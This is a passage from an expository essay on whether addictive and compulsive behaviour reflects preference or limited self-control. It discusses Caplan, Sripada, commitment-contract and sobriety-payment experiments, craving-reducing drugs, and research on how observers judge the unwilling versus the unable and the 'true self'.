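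Another of Alexander's objections is weaker. He argued that some depressed people choose a gunshot over a normal life, and so count as genuinely constrained under the test. But a threat of death gives little incentive to someone who already wants to die, so their choice is weak evidence of what they were able to do. Alexander also complained that Caplan could explain any result as a preference. Caplan accepts some constraints, including genuine hallucinations, but his exception for lexicographic preferences makes it hard to prove him wrong in a disputed case.

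### Sripada's model of limited control

Alexander and Caplan do agree that people always act on their strongest motive. Sripada (2022) rejects this claim in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*. He thinks revealed preference, which depends on that claim, works well enough in everyday life but fails for many mental disorders.

In his alternative, people have spontaneous tendencies, which he calls pulses. These include cravings, habits, intrusive thoughts and the pull of a noise on someone's attention. A pulse leads to action unless something stops it, and people can often stop one that conflicts with their goals. In one standard experiment, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour, which means suppressing the tendency to read the word. In brain-imaging studies, smokers and dieters look at pictures of cigarettes or rich food and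 reduce their cravings on request by shifting their attention or thinking of something else.

This ability to regulate pulses has limits, so a person can sincerely have one goal and act on a pulse that conflicts with it. According to Sripada, the limits become visible over days, months or years. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any one urge to wash their hands, but the urges may come hundreds of times a day. Resisting them is unpleasant and uses the same limited mental capacity as planning and solving problems, which leaves less for everything else. Sripada calls this a cumulative burden, and eventually the person gives in.

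Sripada treats fallibility as a different limit and uses ADHD as his example. People with ADHD successfully ignore most distractions, and doing so need not be especially unpleasant. But they face so many distractions that even a small failure rate leads to missed appointments and unfinished work. Sripada says the same kind of explanation applies to addiction, though he does not work through that case in the chapter.

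Suppose Nora has 20 urges to pour a glass each evening and a 95 per cent chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. She would therefore drink on about 64 per cent of evenings, or between four and five times a week, even though she is very likely to resist any single urge.

| Chance of resisting each urge | Chance of a dry evening (20 urges) | Chance of a dry week (140 urges) | Chance of a dry year (7,300 urges) |
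|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 48% |

Real urges are probably not independent. If Nora's failures cluster on a few bad evenings, she will have more dry evenings than the table suggests for the same overall success rate. But a high success rate would still not guarantee a dry month.

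Sripada replies that the gun-to-the-head test is too short for these limits to matter. Suppose a threat raised Nora's chance of resisting each urge to 99.99 per cent. She would almost certainly get through one evening at gunpoint, but if the gunman stayed for a year, she would be slightly more likely than not to be shot.

Caplan could answer that Nora would resist more urges if she tried harder, and that disliking the effort is a preference like any other. That may be true of the unpleasantness of resisting, but her limited mental capacity looks more like a budget. A tenant on a low wage could buy a $2,000 coat at gunpoint by not paying her rent, but her wage still constrains her because she can't afford both. Similarly, Nora may be able to go an evening without drinking, or to deal with her accounts and keep her temper, but not to do all of this every day. If a threat makes her abstain tonight,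 we still don't know what else she had to give up.

### The dilemma about second-order preferences

Many people with mental disorders dislike their symptoms and go through demanding treatment to get rid of them. Sripada argues that Caplan can't explain this. If a woman with ADHD prefers variety to being organised, it is puzzling that she sees a psychiatrist month after month to become more organised.

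Caplan might say that the patient is responding to other people's disapproval. Sripada answers that the disapproval should then count as part of the option of being distracted. If she prefers being organised and avoiding trouble to that option, then on Caplan's theory she will be organised. If she prefers distraction even with the trouble, she has no reason to be at the clinic.

Caplan's other reply, in a blog post called *The Depression Preference*, is that depressed people prefer to lie in bed but have a "meta-preference" against having that preference. Frankfurt would call this a second-order desire. Sripada responds with a dilemma. If the preference for lying in bed is stronger, it is unclear why the person keeps going to a clinic to get rid of it. If the meta-preference is stronger, the person does not most prefer to lie in bed, and some constraint must be preventing them from getting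 what they most want.

The first half of the dilemma has an answer. Nora could consistently rank a sober evening without a craving first, an evening with wine second, and a sober evening with a craving last. By eight o'clock the craving has arrived and the first option is gone, so she drinks. In the morning she goes to the clinic, because treatment might bring the first option back. Both times she chooses the available option she prefers most.

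But anyone who gives this answer concedes most of what Sripada wanted. A sober evening without a craving is outside Nora's budget set, and no threat can change that. Alexander makes the same point about itches. People can choose whether to scratch, but not whether to suffer if they don't. Nora could obey a gunman who told her to stop drinking, but not one who told her to stop craving a drink. The test therefore classifies her drinking as a preference and her craving as a constraint, and she can truthfully say that she wants to stop.

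Suppose Nora's doctor offers her $20 for each dry evening, and she takes the money and abstains. Then she isn't drinking by reflex, and if Watson is right that weak-willed drinkers are unable to resist, he can only mean that they can't resist without a new reason to. The doctor also learns that $20 more than makes up for a dry evening, including the craving, but doesn't learn why Nora has been drinking, as with the bonus in the two models.

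Paying people to abstain for longer might reveal more. *Risk factors for harmful alcohol consumption among employees and intervention strategies* describes a study of 106 people who wanted to drink less or stop. They estimated how likely they were to abstain for a day, a week, a month or a year in return for different payments. They thought they were more likely to succeed for more money and for shorter periods. Both readings predict this, since a longer period means giving up more drinks and resisting more urges. The answers were also only guesses about hypothetical payments.

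The doctor could instead offer Nora a real $600, payable only if she stays dry for 30 days. If she prefers the wine to the money, we would expect her to turn the offer down, or to drop out once she decides the money isn't worth staying dry for. On Sripada's model, she might accept, resist hundreds of urges, and then drink on the twenty-third evening even though she still wants the $600 more than the wine.

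## Experiments in which people bind themselves or have an obstacle removed

Paying a neighbour to take the wine away makes sense for Nora only if, at breakfast, she expects to drink it at eight that evening and does not want to. A reader of Caplan's first post about stickK on Econlib complained that the only evidence for lost self-control is what people say about themselves, and that they have good reason to lie. Economists have tried to avoid relying on such reports by looking for people who will give up money or freedom to restrict their own later choices.

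If people pay, that supports the lack-of-power reading. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because a person can lack self-control without knowing it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, distinguish how people want to behave, how they expect to behave, and how they then behave. Suppose Nora wants to drink on no evenings next week but will drink on five. If she is sophisticated, she expects to drink on five and has a reason to pay for help. If she is naive, she expects to drink on none and sees no need for help. She may also be partly aware and expect to drink on two.

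### Savings accounts, cigarettes and phones

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered 710 of them an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so customers gained only the restriction. Of the 710 customers, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. Most of those 202 also paid for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key.

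After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group, a small difference of about $8 a person. Ashraf and colleagues had also asked everyone to choose between imaginary sums of money available at different times. Women who were impatient about money they could have now, but more patient about the same delay in the future, were more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it could have been due to chance.

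This link to time inconsistency matters because even a customer with excellent self-control could want a locked account. For example, the account protects savings from relatives who ask for a loan, a motive that other researchers have suggested for farmers in Malawi.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which to deposit their own money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine, and depositors who failed lost their money to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted the offer. Even so, the smokers who received it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. The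 three disclose that Karlan was president of stickK and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

Phone users have been much more willing to restrict themselves. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once the time ran out. Without being paid to, 78 per cent of the group set limits below their usual use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's time on the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, its members were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

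The same people also undid some of their own restrictions. Their limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use. They actually cut less than half of that, mainly because the app let them postpone a limit when they reached it. About half of the time they saved on the six apps went to other apps.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, used these results to estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less on average if they had no self-control problems. Those problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues caution that their surveys guided people through setting limits to match their ideal use, and that simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect.

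### Drinkers who gave up money to be paid for sobriety

The people most like Nora in these experiments are 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. For *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Schilbach recruited them because they drank about three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, each man visited an office in the evening and took a breath test. Schilbach paid one group 90 rupees a visit whether they were drunk or sober, and a second group 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they had not. A third group tried these sobriety payments for three days and then chose between them and a flat payment for the following week.

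He varied the flat payment to find out why men chose as they did. A man who turned down a flat 90 rupees might have expected to be sober on most days and earn more. With a flat payment of 120 rupees, the sobriety payments could never earn him more, and they would cost him 60 rupees each time he arrived after drinking. About half the men still chose them. With a flat payment of 150 rupees, the sobriety payments would cost him 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of a day's earnings, even if he was sober every time. About a third of the men still chose them.

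A man content with his drinking should have taken the 150 rupees, as should the rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model. Some of the men may have wanted to impress the researchers, but they chose three times in two weeks, with real money at stake, and the share who chose sobriety payments rose slightly.

The payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but total drinking hardly fell, because most of those who responded started drinking later in the day. Many of the men had said that they strongly wanted to drink less, but they paid for a sober working day and partly got it.

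In most other experiments, people have been much less willing to pay. Schilbach collected the results of earlier studies, and the table compares his own results with those of four studies in which people chose a restriction both with and without a certain cost.

| People and restriction | Accepted with no certain cost | Accepted at a certain cost | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers, sobriety payments | About 50% | About 33% | A tenth of daily earnings |
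| Kenyan dairy farmers, less frequent pay | 91% | 86% | 15% of the milk price |
| American students, work task (2015) | 59% | 9% | $0.25 |
| American students, work task (2018) | 45% | 21% | $0.22 |
| American students, work task (2018, second study) | 48% | 24% | $1 |

If 25 cents put most students off, they can't have thought they needed the restriction much. The drivers had more reason to pay, because they had been drinking for over a decade on average, many of them almost daily, and knew what to expect of themselves. They were also giving up the researcher's money, which may be easier than giving up one's own. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 47 per cent of people accepted a possible penalty when the researchers supplied the money, but only 22 per cent did when they risked their own.

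### What low take-up shows

Just over six years after predicting that stickK would remain a niche business, Caplan checked on it for Econlib (2014). The company claimed credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, about what 340 packet-a-day smokers get through in a year. Caplan thought this was impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards. He asked how much smokers can care about quitting if they won't take a weekly cheek swab to keep themselves honest.

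One of his readers pointed out that Weight Watchers is a large international company whose members step on a scale in front of one another at least once a month. So people do buy restrictions, though perhaps not as bets against themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Buy self-constraint at StickK.com* (2007) had also predicted that stickK would fail, but it divided the people who wouldn't sign up into those who don't really want to change and those who won't give up control. People in the second group might be entirely sincere about their goals.

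Other people expect to manage without help, so they don't sign up. In a study published in 2006, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier tracked the contracts and visits of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

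Some members may have chosen the flat fee as a commitment device, since it makes each extra visit free. But members on monthly contracts, which cost more and let them cancel at any time, were 17 per cent more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than members on annual contracts. DellaVigna and Malmendier concluded that overconfidence was a leading explanation, because members who overestimate their self-control expect to go more often than they do and put off cancelling. Such members would see little point in a stickK contract. Allcott and colleagues found a smaller error of the same kind among phone users. Those without limits underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, even after being reminded of their recent use.

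People who know they are likely to fail may still refuse to sign up, because they also expect to pay the penalty. Suppose that at breakfast Nora values a dry evening at $20 more than an evening with wine. She can pledge $50 that she loses if she drinks. She expects to stay dry on 30 per cent of evenings without the pledge and 60 per cent with it. On average, she would gain 0.3 × $20 = $6 an evening from the extra dry evenings but lose 0.4 × $50 = $20 in penalties, so she should refuse. If the pledge would keep her dry on 95 per cent of evenings, she would gain 0.65 × $20 = $13 and lose only $2.50, so she should accept, even though her wish to stop is no stronger than in the first case.

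Caplan could answer that she should pledge $500. That might work better, but it would also cost her more if she slipped or had a good reason to make an exception, such as a friend's wedding. Extending an argument by Laibson (2015), Carrera and colleagues show that this kind of uncertainty can eliminate demand for commitment. In one simple version of their model, people who think they have a moderate bias towards the present want no contract if the effort would outweigh the benefit at least one time in five.

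Experiments support this account. Carrera and colleagues told gym members how often they had been going and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This reduced the share who accepted contracts to exercise more by 8 percentage points. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2019) offered low-income people a savings account with a deposit schedule and a penalty for breaking it, both of which they chose themselves. Of those who signed up, 55 per cent broke the schedule and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to hold them to it. People who seemed fully aware of their time inconsistency were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. John suggests that partly aware people adopt weak commitments and then break them, while fully aware people are more careful about which ones they accept.

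Alexander replied to Caplan that the part of the mind that defeats a resolution may also defeat the decision to sign a contract. The rickshaw drivers' breath tests fit this idea. The more alcohol a driver had in his blood when Schilbach asked him to choose, the less likely he was to choose sobriety payments. The alcohol may have changed what he wanted, or he may have known from the previous days that the payments did not keep him sober. Either way, an observer who wants to know whether Nora would bind herself should ask her at other times as well as at nine in the evening.

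### People who accepted contracts in both directions

High take-up of a commitment contract can also mislead about how many people want to bind themselves. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between a certain $80 and $80 paid only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Members could only lose money by choosing the conditional payment, so choosing it would usually be taken as a wish to bind themselves to exercise, and 49 per cent did. When the researchers also offered $80 on condition that the member went no more than 11 times, 31 per cent accepted. Of the people who accepted the contract for more visits, 43 per cent also accepted the contract for fewer.

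Nobody has a use for both restrictions. The members seem to have understood the offers, since the instructions underlined the difference and frequent visitors correctly thought they were more likely to meet the first condition and less likely to meet the second. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, while others like to say yes or trust that a researcher is offering something good. Even random mistakes can make a contract look more popular than it is. If 5 per cent of people want it and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, about 14 per cent will accept it.

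A contract's success doesn't show that the person wanted it, either. Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, whether or not they had said they wanted it. The contract led those who had wanted it to make 3.5 more visits, and those who had turned it down to make 4 more. The Philippine smokers' test results are likewise evidence that having money at stake helps people stop smoking. Their choice to hand over their own money is better evidence that they wanted to stop.

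Using a different method, the gym experiment did find signs that members wanted help with self-control. If a woman expects to go to the gym eight times, a reward of an extra $1 a visit is worth about $8 to her as income. If she would give up $10 to get the reward, the other $2 suggests that she values being pushed to go more often. By this measure, members valued each extra visit at between $1.78 and $3 on average. When the researchers told members that people overestimate their visits, this value rose but acceptance of the contracts fell. So members knew, to some extent, that they would go less often than they wanted, but their decisions about contracts were a poor guide to which of them knew it.

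Allcott and colleagues argue that this criticism applies less to their phone users, who set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger desire to cut down. Schilbach has a good answer too, because a third of his drivers accepted a guaranteed loss. But he did not offer to pay anyone for arriving drunk, so it's unclear how many would have accepted that offer too.

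Nora's doctor could make the same check by offering her two contracts on different days, one that costs her $50 if she drinks and one that costs her $50 if she doesn't. If she signs both, she is probably trying to please the doctor.

### Removing an obstacle

Commitment experiments depend on people recognising their own problem. Researchers can avoid relying on this by removing a suspected obstacle and watching whether people then move towards their stated goal. If Nora wants to stop drinking but an obstacle prevents her, she should drink less once it is removed, whereas removing it should make little difference if she prefers to drink.

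One possible obstacle is that people forget their intentions or don't notice the moment to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has people turn a goal into an if-then plan, such as "If it is eight o'clock, I will ring my sister." The plan links a cue to a response so that the person doesn't have to decide again at the time. It offers no reward or new reason to act. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

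Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2011 with flu vaccination reminders at an American company. About 33 per cent of employees who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated, and the rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those also prompted to write down a date and time. The prompt would have given people who privately preferred to skip the injection little reason to change their minds. Forgetting or putting it off is a better explanation for the few who got vaccinated because of the prompt, though writing down a date may also feel like making a promise. The experiment reveals much less about the majority, who stayed away with or without the prompt.

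This kind of plan should help Nora if she pours the first glass without thinking, but it may not help much on an evening when she has been thinking about wine since lunch.

In Chennai, alcohol seems to have been an obstacle to saving. Schilbach let every driver save at the study office and promised a bonus of 10 or 20 per cent on whatever they still had there at the end of the study. Half the men could withdraw their savings on any evening, and the other half had to leave them until the end. Men who received sobriety payments saved over 50 per cent more than men who received similar sums regardless of their drinking. Neither their earnings nor their spending on alcohol changed enough to explain the difference.

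Locking up the savings also made men save more, but it had no additional effect on those who received sobriety payments. We would expect this if drinking had led the men to spend money they would have saved when sober, because either sobriety or a lock alone would then prevent that spending. It's less certain that the extra saving brought them closer to a stated goal, since Schilbach chose them for how much they drank and not for any declared wish to save.

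### What a craving-reducing drug changes

For Nora, the obvious obstacle to remove is the craving. Doctors have prescribed disulfiram and naltrexone for alcohol dependence for decades. Disulfiram doesn't reduce craving, but it makes people ill if they drink, so a woman who takes it at breakfast is using a commitment device. Naltrexone can reduce craving, and it blocks receptors in the brain that contribute to the pleasure of drinking. In a 2023 review of trials, Melissa McPheeters and colleagues estimated that for every 11 people who take naltrexone tablets instead of a placebo, one fewer returns to heavy drinking.

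When people who want to drink less take naltrexone and then drink less, this does not by itself show that the drug lifted a constraint, because a drug can also reduce drinking in people who have not asked for help. In a 2025 trial, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave weekly injections of either a placebo or semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, to 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. Over nine weeks, those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but did not have fewer drinking days. Some of them may have privately wished to cut down. But if the drug would also reduce drinking in someone content with how much they drink, its success does not show that the person taking it wanted to stop.

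Whether such a drug lifts a constraint or changes a preference depends partly on what it does. Earlier, Nora ranked a sober evening without a craving first, an evening with wine second, and a sober evening with a craving last. A drug that only removes the craving lifts a constraint, because it makes her first choice available without changing her ranking. A drug that makes wine less enjoyable lowers the evening with wine in her ranking, so it changes her preference in the ordinary sense. Naltrexone may do both, and a record of how much she drinks would not separate the two effects.

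Nora's attitude to the change also matters. Suppose a drug took away a violinist's love of music and she stopped practising. Nobody would say that it had freed her to do what she really wanted, unless she had been longing to be rid of her obsession with the violin. A drug weakens a strong desire in both women, but they differ in whether they wanted to lose that desire, which depends on their second-order preferences. A trial that measures only drinks and cravings cannot identify those preferences.

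The decision to take the drug is better evidence, provided that Nora knows what it does and nobody is pressing her. With tablets, she has to decide every day, and she might skip one because she forgot, felt sick from the drug, or was looking forward to wine. Naltrexone also comes as a monthly injection, which she could have on a calm morning and could not undo that evening. She might have the first injection to please the doctor, but by the time the second is due, she will have had a month of evenings with less craving and perhaps less pleasure in wine. If she returns for it without a reminder, it is hard to argue that she preferred things as they were before. If she doesn't return, the doctor should ask about nausea and cost before concluding that she missed enjoying wine.

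## Experiments on how observers tell unwilling from unable

Nora's friends will decide whether she really wants to stop drinking by watching her for a few weeks, rather than by offering her $600 or a pair of contradictory contracts. They may well all reach the same conclusion. Psychologists have studied what people rely on when they make these everyday judgments, beginning with children too young to have a theory of willpower.

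### Infants, chimpanzees and dogs

In 2005 Tanya Behne and colleagues published an experiment in which a woman handed toys to infants across a table. Now and then the infant did not get a toy, either because the woman was unwilling to hand it over (she teased the infant with it or kept it to play with) or because she was unable to (for example, she dropped it). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the woman was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Infants of 6 months showed no difference.

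Call, Hare and colleagues had already run a similar test with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004). A human passed food to the ape through a glass panel, but on some trials did not. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the unwilling human stared at the food, ate it, or teased the ape with it. The researchers paired each of these actions with two similar ones, closely matching how the food moved and where the human looked, in which the human tried to hand the food over and failed. For instance, they paired teasing with clumsily dropping the food on the way. Without training, the chimpanzees did more to get a response when the human was unwilling than when the human was unable, and they gave up and left sooner.

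The pairing makes it less likely that the apes were reacting only to the movement of the food. But they may still have waited without understanding what the human wanted, simply because they had learned that people who fumble with food usually hand it over eventually.

Dogs also respond differently to unwilling and unable people. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, found that dogs waited longer before approaching food when a person had withheld it on purpose than when the person had failed to deliver it. In *Unwilling or unable?*, a later study that tracked the movements of 96 pet dogs in three dimensions, the dogs were more impatient with an unwilling person than with an unable one. But when the dogs could later choose between the two people, they did not prefer the one who had tried to feed them.

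Young children do not always use the distinction either. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, showed 12-month-olds a circle trying to climb a hill. If another character had helped the circle to the top, the infants looked longer when the circle later approached a character that had hindered it, as though they had expected it to approach the helper. If the helper had tried and failed, they looked equally long whichever character the circle approached. The review *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* concludes that infants consider intentions when they evaluate others, yet preschool children asked for a moral judgment go mostly by what happened. A child may therefore blame someone for failing even after noticing that the person tried.

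In these experiments, the obstacle was outside the person and the effort to overcome it was visible. Nobody tested an adult who wanted to hand over the toy but could not bring herself to part with it. That would be the closest match to Nora, who pours her wine without fumbling. If she is trying to stop, she does it at other times, such as on the morning she rings the clinic. A friend who sees her only at dinner sees behavior much more like that of the woman who kept the toy.

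### Weighing reward against cost

Older observers can do more than watch for fumbling. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from an early age people assume that others choose whatever brings them the most reward relative to its cost. If an action *A* leads to an outcome *S*, the value of acting is

*U*(*A*, *S*) = *R*(*S*) − *C*(*A*),

where *R* is the reward of the outcome and *C* is the cost of the action. An observer who sees what someone does can then work backwards to the rewards and costs that would have made it the best choice. Costs differ from one person to another, because a task that is easy for a competent person can be hard or impossible for someone else.

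Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested this idea with five- and six-year-olds. In one experiment, the children learned which snacks two puppets liked. One snack was on a low box and another on a high box, and both puppets took the low one. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children tended to pick the one whose favourite snack was on the high box.

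An example with invented numbers shows why this is a good answer. Suppose a puppet gets 10 from its favourite snack and 4 from the other, and the effort of climbing subtracts 3 if the puppet is capable. If its favourite is on the high box, a capable puppet gets 10 − 3 = 7 by climbing and 4 by staying down, so it should climb. If the puppet stays down anyway, the effort of climbing must subtract at least 6, most likely because it can't climb. If its favourite is on the low box, a capable puppet gets 10 by staying down and only 4 − 3 = 1 by climbing. The puppet would stay down whether or not it could climb, so an observer can't infer its ability from its choice.

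The children could draw this conclusion only because they already knew what the puppets liked. If they had known instead that both puppets could climb easily, they could have worked out what the puppets liked. The children could also set up informative tests themselves. Putting a puppet's favourite snack on the high box tests whether it can climb, whereas observers learn little from a puppet that has no reason to go up.

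Even two-year-olds have some understanding that the meaning of a refusal depends on how much effort helping would take. In the 2015 study *Not So Innocent*, Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz showed young children two puppets, one of which needed more effort than the other to work a toy. Both puppets then refused to help someone with it. The children thought the less competent puppet was nicer. It had a better excuse, since the competent puppet could have helped easily and evidently did not want to.

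The children could see how high the box was, but nobody can see how hard it is for Nora to leave the bottle alone. An observer doesn't know what she wants either, since that is the question to be answered. Suppose two friends each start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants to stop drinking. Both assume that she drinks on one evening in ten if she wants to stop and is able to, and every evening otherwise. The first friend is 90 per cent sure that she is able to resist, and the second is 90 per cent sure that she isn't. They both see her drink one evening.

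| | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Nora is able to resist, before watching | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that she wants to stop, before watching | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that she wants to stop, after seeing her drink once | 16% | 48% |
| Chance that she wants to stop, after seeing her drink every evening for a year | 9% | 47% |

The friends reason in the same way from the same evidence, but the first concludes that Nora is probably making excuses, while the second learns almost nothing. If she drinks every evening, another year of watching will not make them agree, because it only rules out the possibility that she both wants to stop and is able to. How they judge the remaining possibilities depends on what they assumed about her at the start.

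The calculus also assumes that people do whatever is best for them once costs are counted. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs a normative assumption of this kind. It works well for puppets and boxes. In Nora's case, it treats her craving as a cost of staying sober, so an evening of drinking becomes a sensible way to avoid that cost. The calculus has no obvious way to account for the impulse in Model B, which moves her to drink and gives her nothing.

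### The "true self" and the observer's morals

Friends of someone like Nora tend to say that the drinking "isn't the real her", or that deep down she doesn't want to quit. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to count whatever they themselves consider good as part of someone's true self.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) includes a study about a person torn between a belief and an impulse, as Nora is. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for anyone who engaged in homosexual behaviour but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired to sleep with other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. The researchers asked participants whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

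Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief was not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. This split doesn't fit the view that the true self is a person's considered judgment, as Watson's account of valuing would suggest, because participants should then have counted both men's beliefs as part of their true selves. It also doesn't fit the view that raw impulses reveal the real person, since participants should then have counted neither belief.

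The same pattern appears when people say what someone values, which suggests that the participants were not only using a vague phrase in a flattering way. In an experiment first run by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder, a man called Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In a second version, Jim believes that he should favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards treating everyone equally and acts on that. In both versions, Jim wishes he could be rid of the pull, which in Frankfurt's terms is a second-order preference against the desire that moves him.

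Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave these stories to 54 students and asked how far they agreed that "despite his conscious beliefs" Jim actually valued what he was drawn to. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), the average was 4.41 when he was drawn to equality and 6.63 when he was drawn to discrimination. The students reached these different conclusions even though they understood Jim's psychology in the same way, giving similar ratings in both versions for how far his beliefs and his feelings drew him that way.

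The hidden-preference reading of Jim's behaviour is that he values something despite his conscious beliefs. The students were more willing to read his behaviour this way when they approved of it.

A companion experiment used stories by Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro to test how people judge weakness of will. In one version, John, a professional assassin, decides that it would be best to find another job, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. In the other, he decides that it would be best to carry on killing, but the next day the feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for peaceful work. In both versions he does the opposite of what he had decided and still thinks best, so he is weak-willed by Davidson's definition. Each of the 139 participants read one version of either this story or a similar one about a robber. On a scale where 9 meant strong agreement that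 the man showed weakness of will, the average rating was 5.73 when he did wrong and 2.74 when he did right.

Part of this difference may be reasonable. Most people have some compassion, so a reader who knows little else about a killer could fairly guess that his sudden reluctance comes from a lasting part of his character. This defence works less well for the political cases, where liberals and conservatives read about the same man and disagreed about whether his belief was part of who he was. One group was wrong, or both were if there is no fact about that, perhaps because the self is the sort of mosaic that Gorman describes.

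People plainly judge these stories by their own morals, but it is less clear that a belief about the true self leads them to do so. In most of their experiments, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe relied on a statistical link between what participants said about the true self and what they said about values or weakness of will. To test for a causal effect, they told 570 people that John was fundamentally good, or fundamentally evil, before giving them one of the stories. Judgments shifted in the expected direction overall, but the shifts were very small, at 0.10 standard deviations for what he valued and 0.16 for weakness of will.

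### Replications and other cultures

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies, but not the one about belief and impulse, with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse and decided whether each change came from the true self or from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or other people.

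One of the stories was about alcoholism. When the change was for the better, 65 per cent of participants attributed it to the person's true self, compared with 35 per cent when it was for the worse, which 60 per cent attributed to the surface self. Participants knew nothing about these people's cravings or what they had said they wanted. If Nora's friends think like this sample, many of them would attribute her sobriety to her true self before hearing anything about her.

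The pattern did not hold for every story. Participants attributed a romantic partner's change for the worse to the true self about as often as a change for the better, and for a boss they attributed the change for the worse to the true self more often. Averaged over all the stories, the difference was still clear, but smaller than in the original study.

Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change in a person came from a true self that had been there all along. Some changes fitted liberal values, such as a sexist person coming to believe in equality, and others fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious. The political result was much stronger than the original.

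| Participants | Changes that fit liberal values | Changes that fit conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman also asked participants directly how good people are deep down. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 on average, and that of the average person's true self at 72. They were slightly more inclined to see the true self in changes they thought society approved of, but these correlations were weak. Some participants found the sudden changes in the stories confusing. The stories also opened with an instruction to imagine someone different from them in almost every way, so the results may not apply to a friend who has known Nora for twenty years.

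Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared people in the United States, Colombia, Russia and Singapore and found that all four groups tended to see the true self as good, as did misanthropes. Not all anthropologists were persuaded. A commentary in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* objected that evidence about how central morality is to the self in different cultures bears only indirectly on whether people everywhere distinguish a true self from the rest of the self. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, whose paper with Knobe and Newman was under discussion, replied that she and her co-authors did not regard universality as settled. Answers to a translated question about the "true self" could reflect the question as much as the culture.

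According to another contribution to the journal club, people explain a choice differently depending on whether they disapprove of it. People who are disgusted by male homosexuality are much more likely to explain a man's homosexual behaviour by a stressful event earlier that day, while people with positive attitudes say he is gay. When a white woman converts to Islam, people who look down on Muslims tend to mention peer pressure or a broken home, while others say she is spiritual. In both cases, disapproving observers attribute the act to an outside cause, so they do not have to treat it as something the person wanted.

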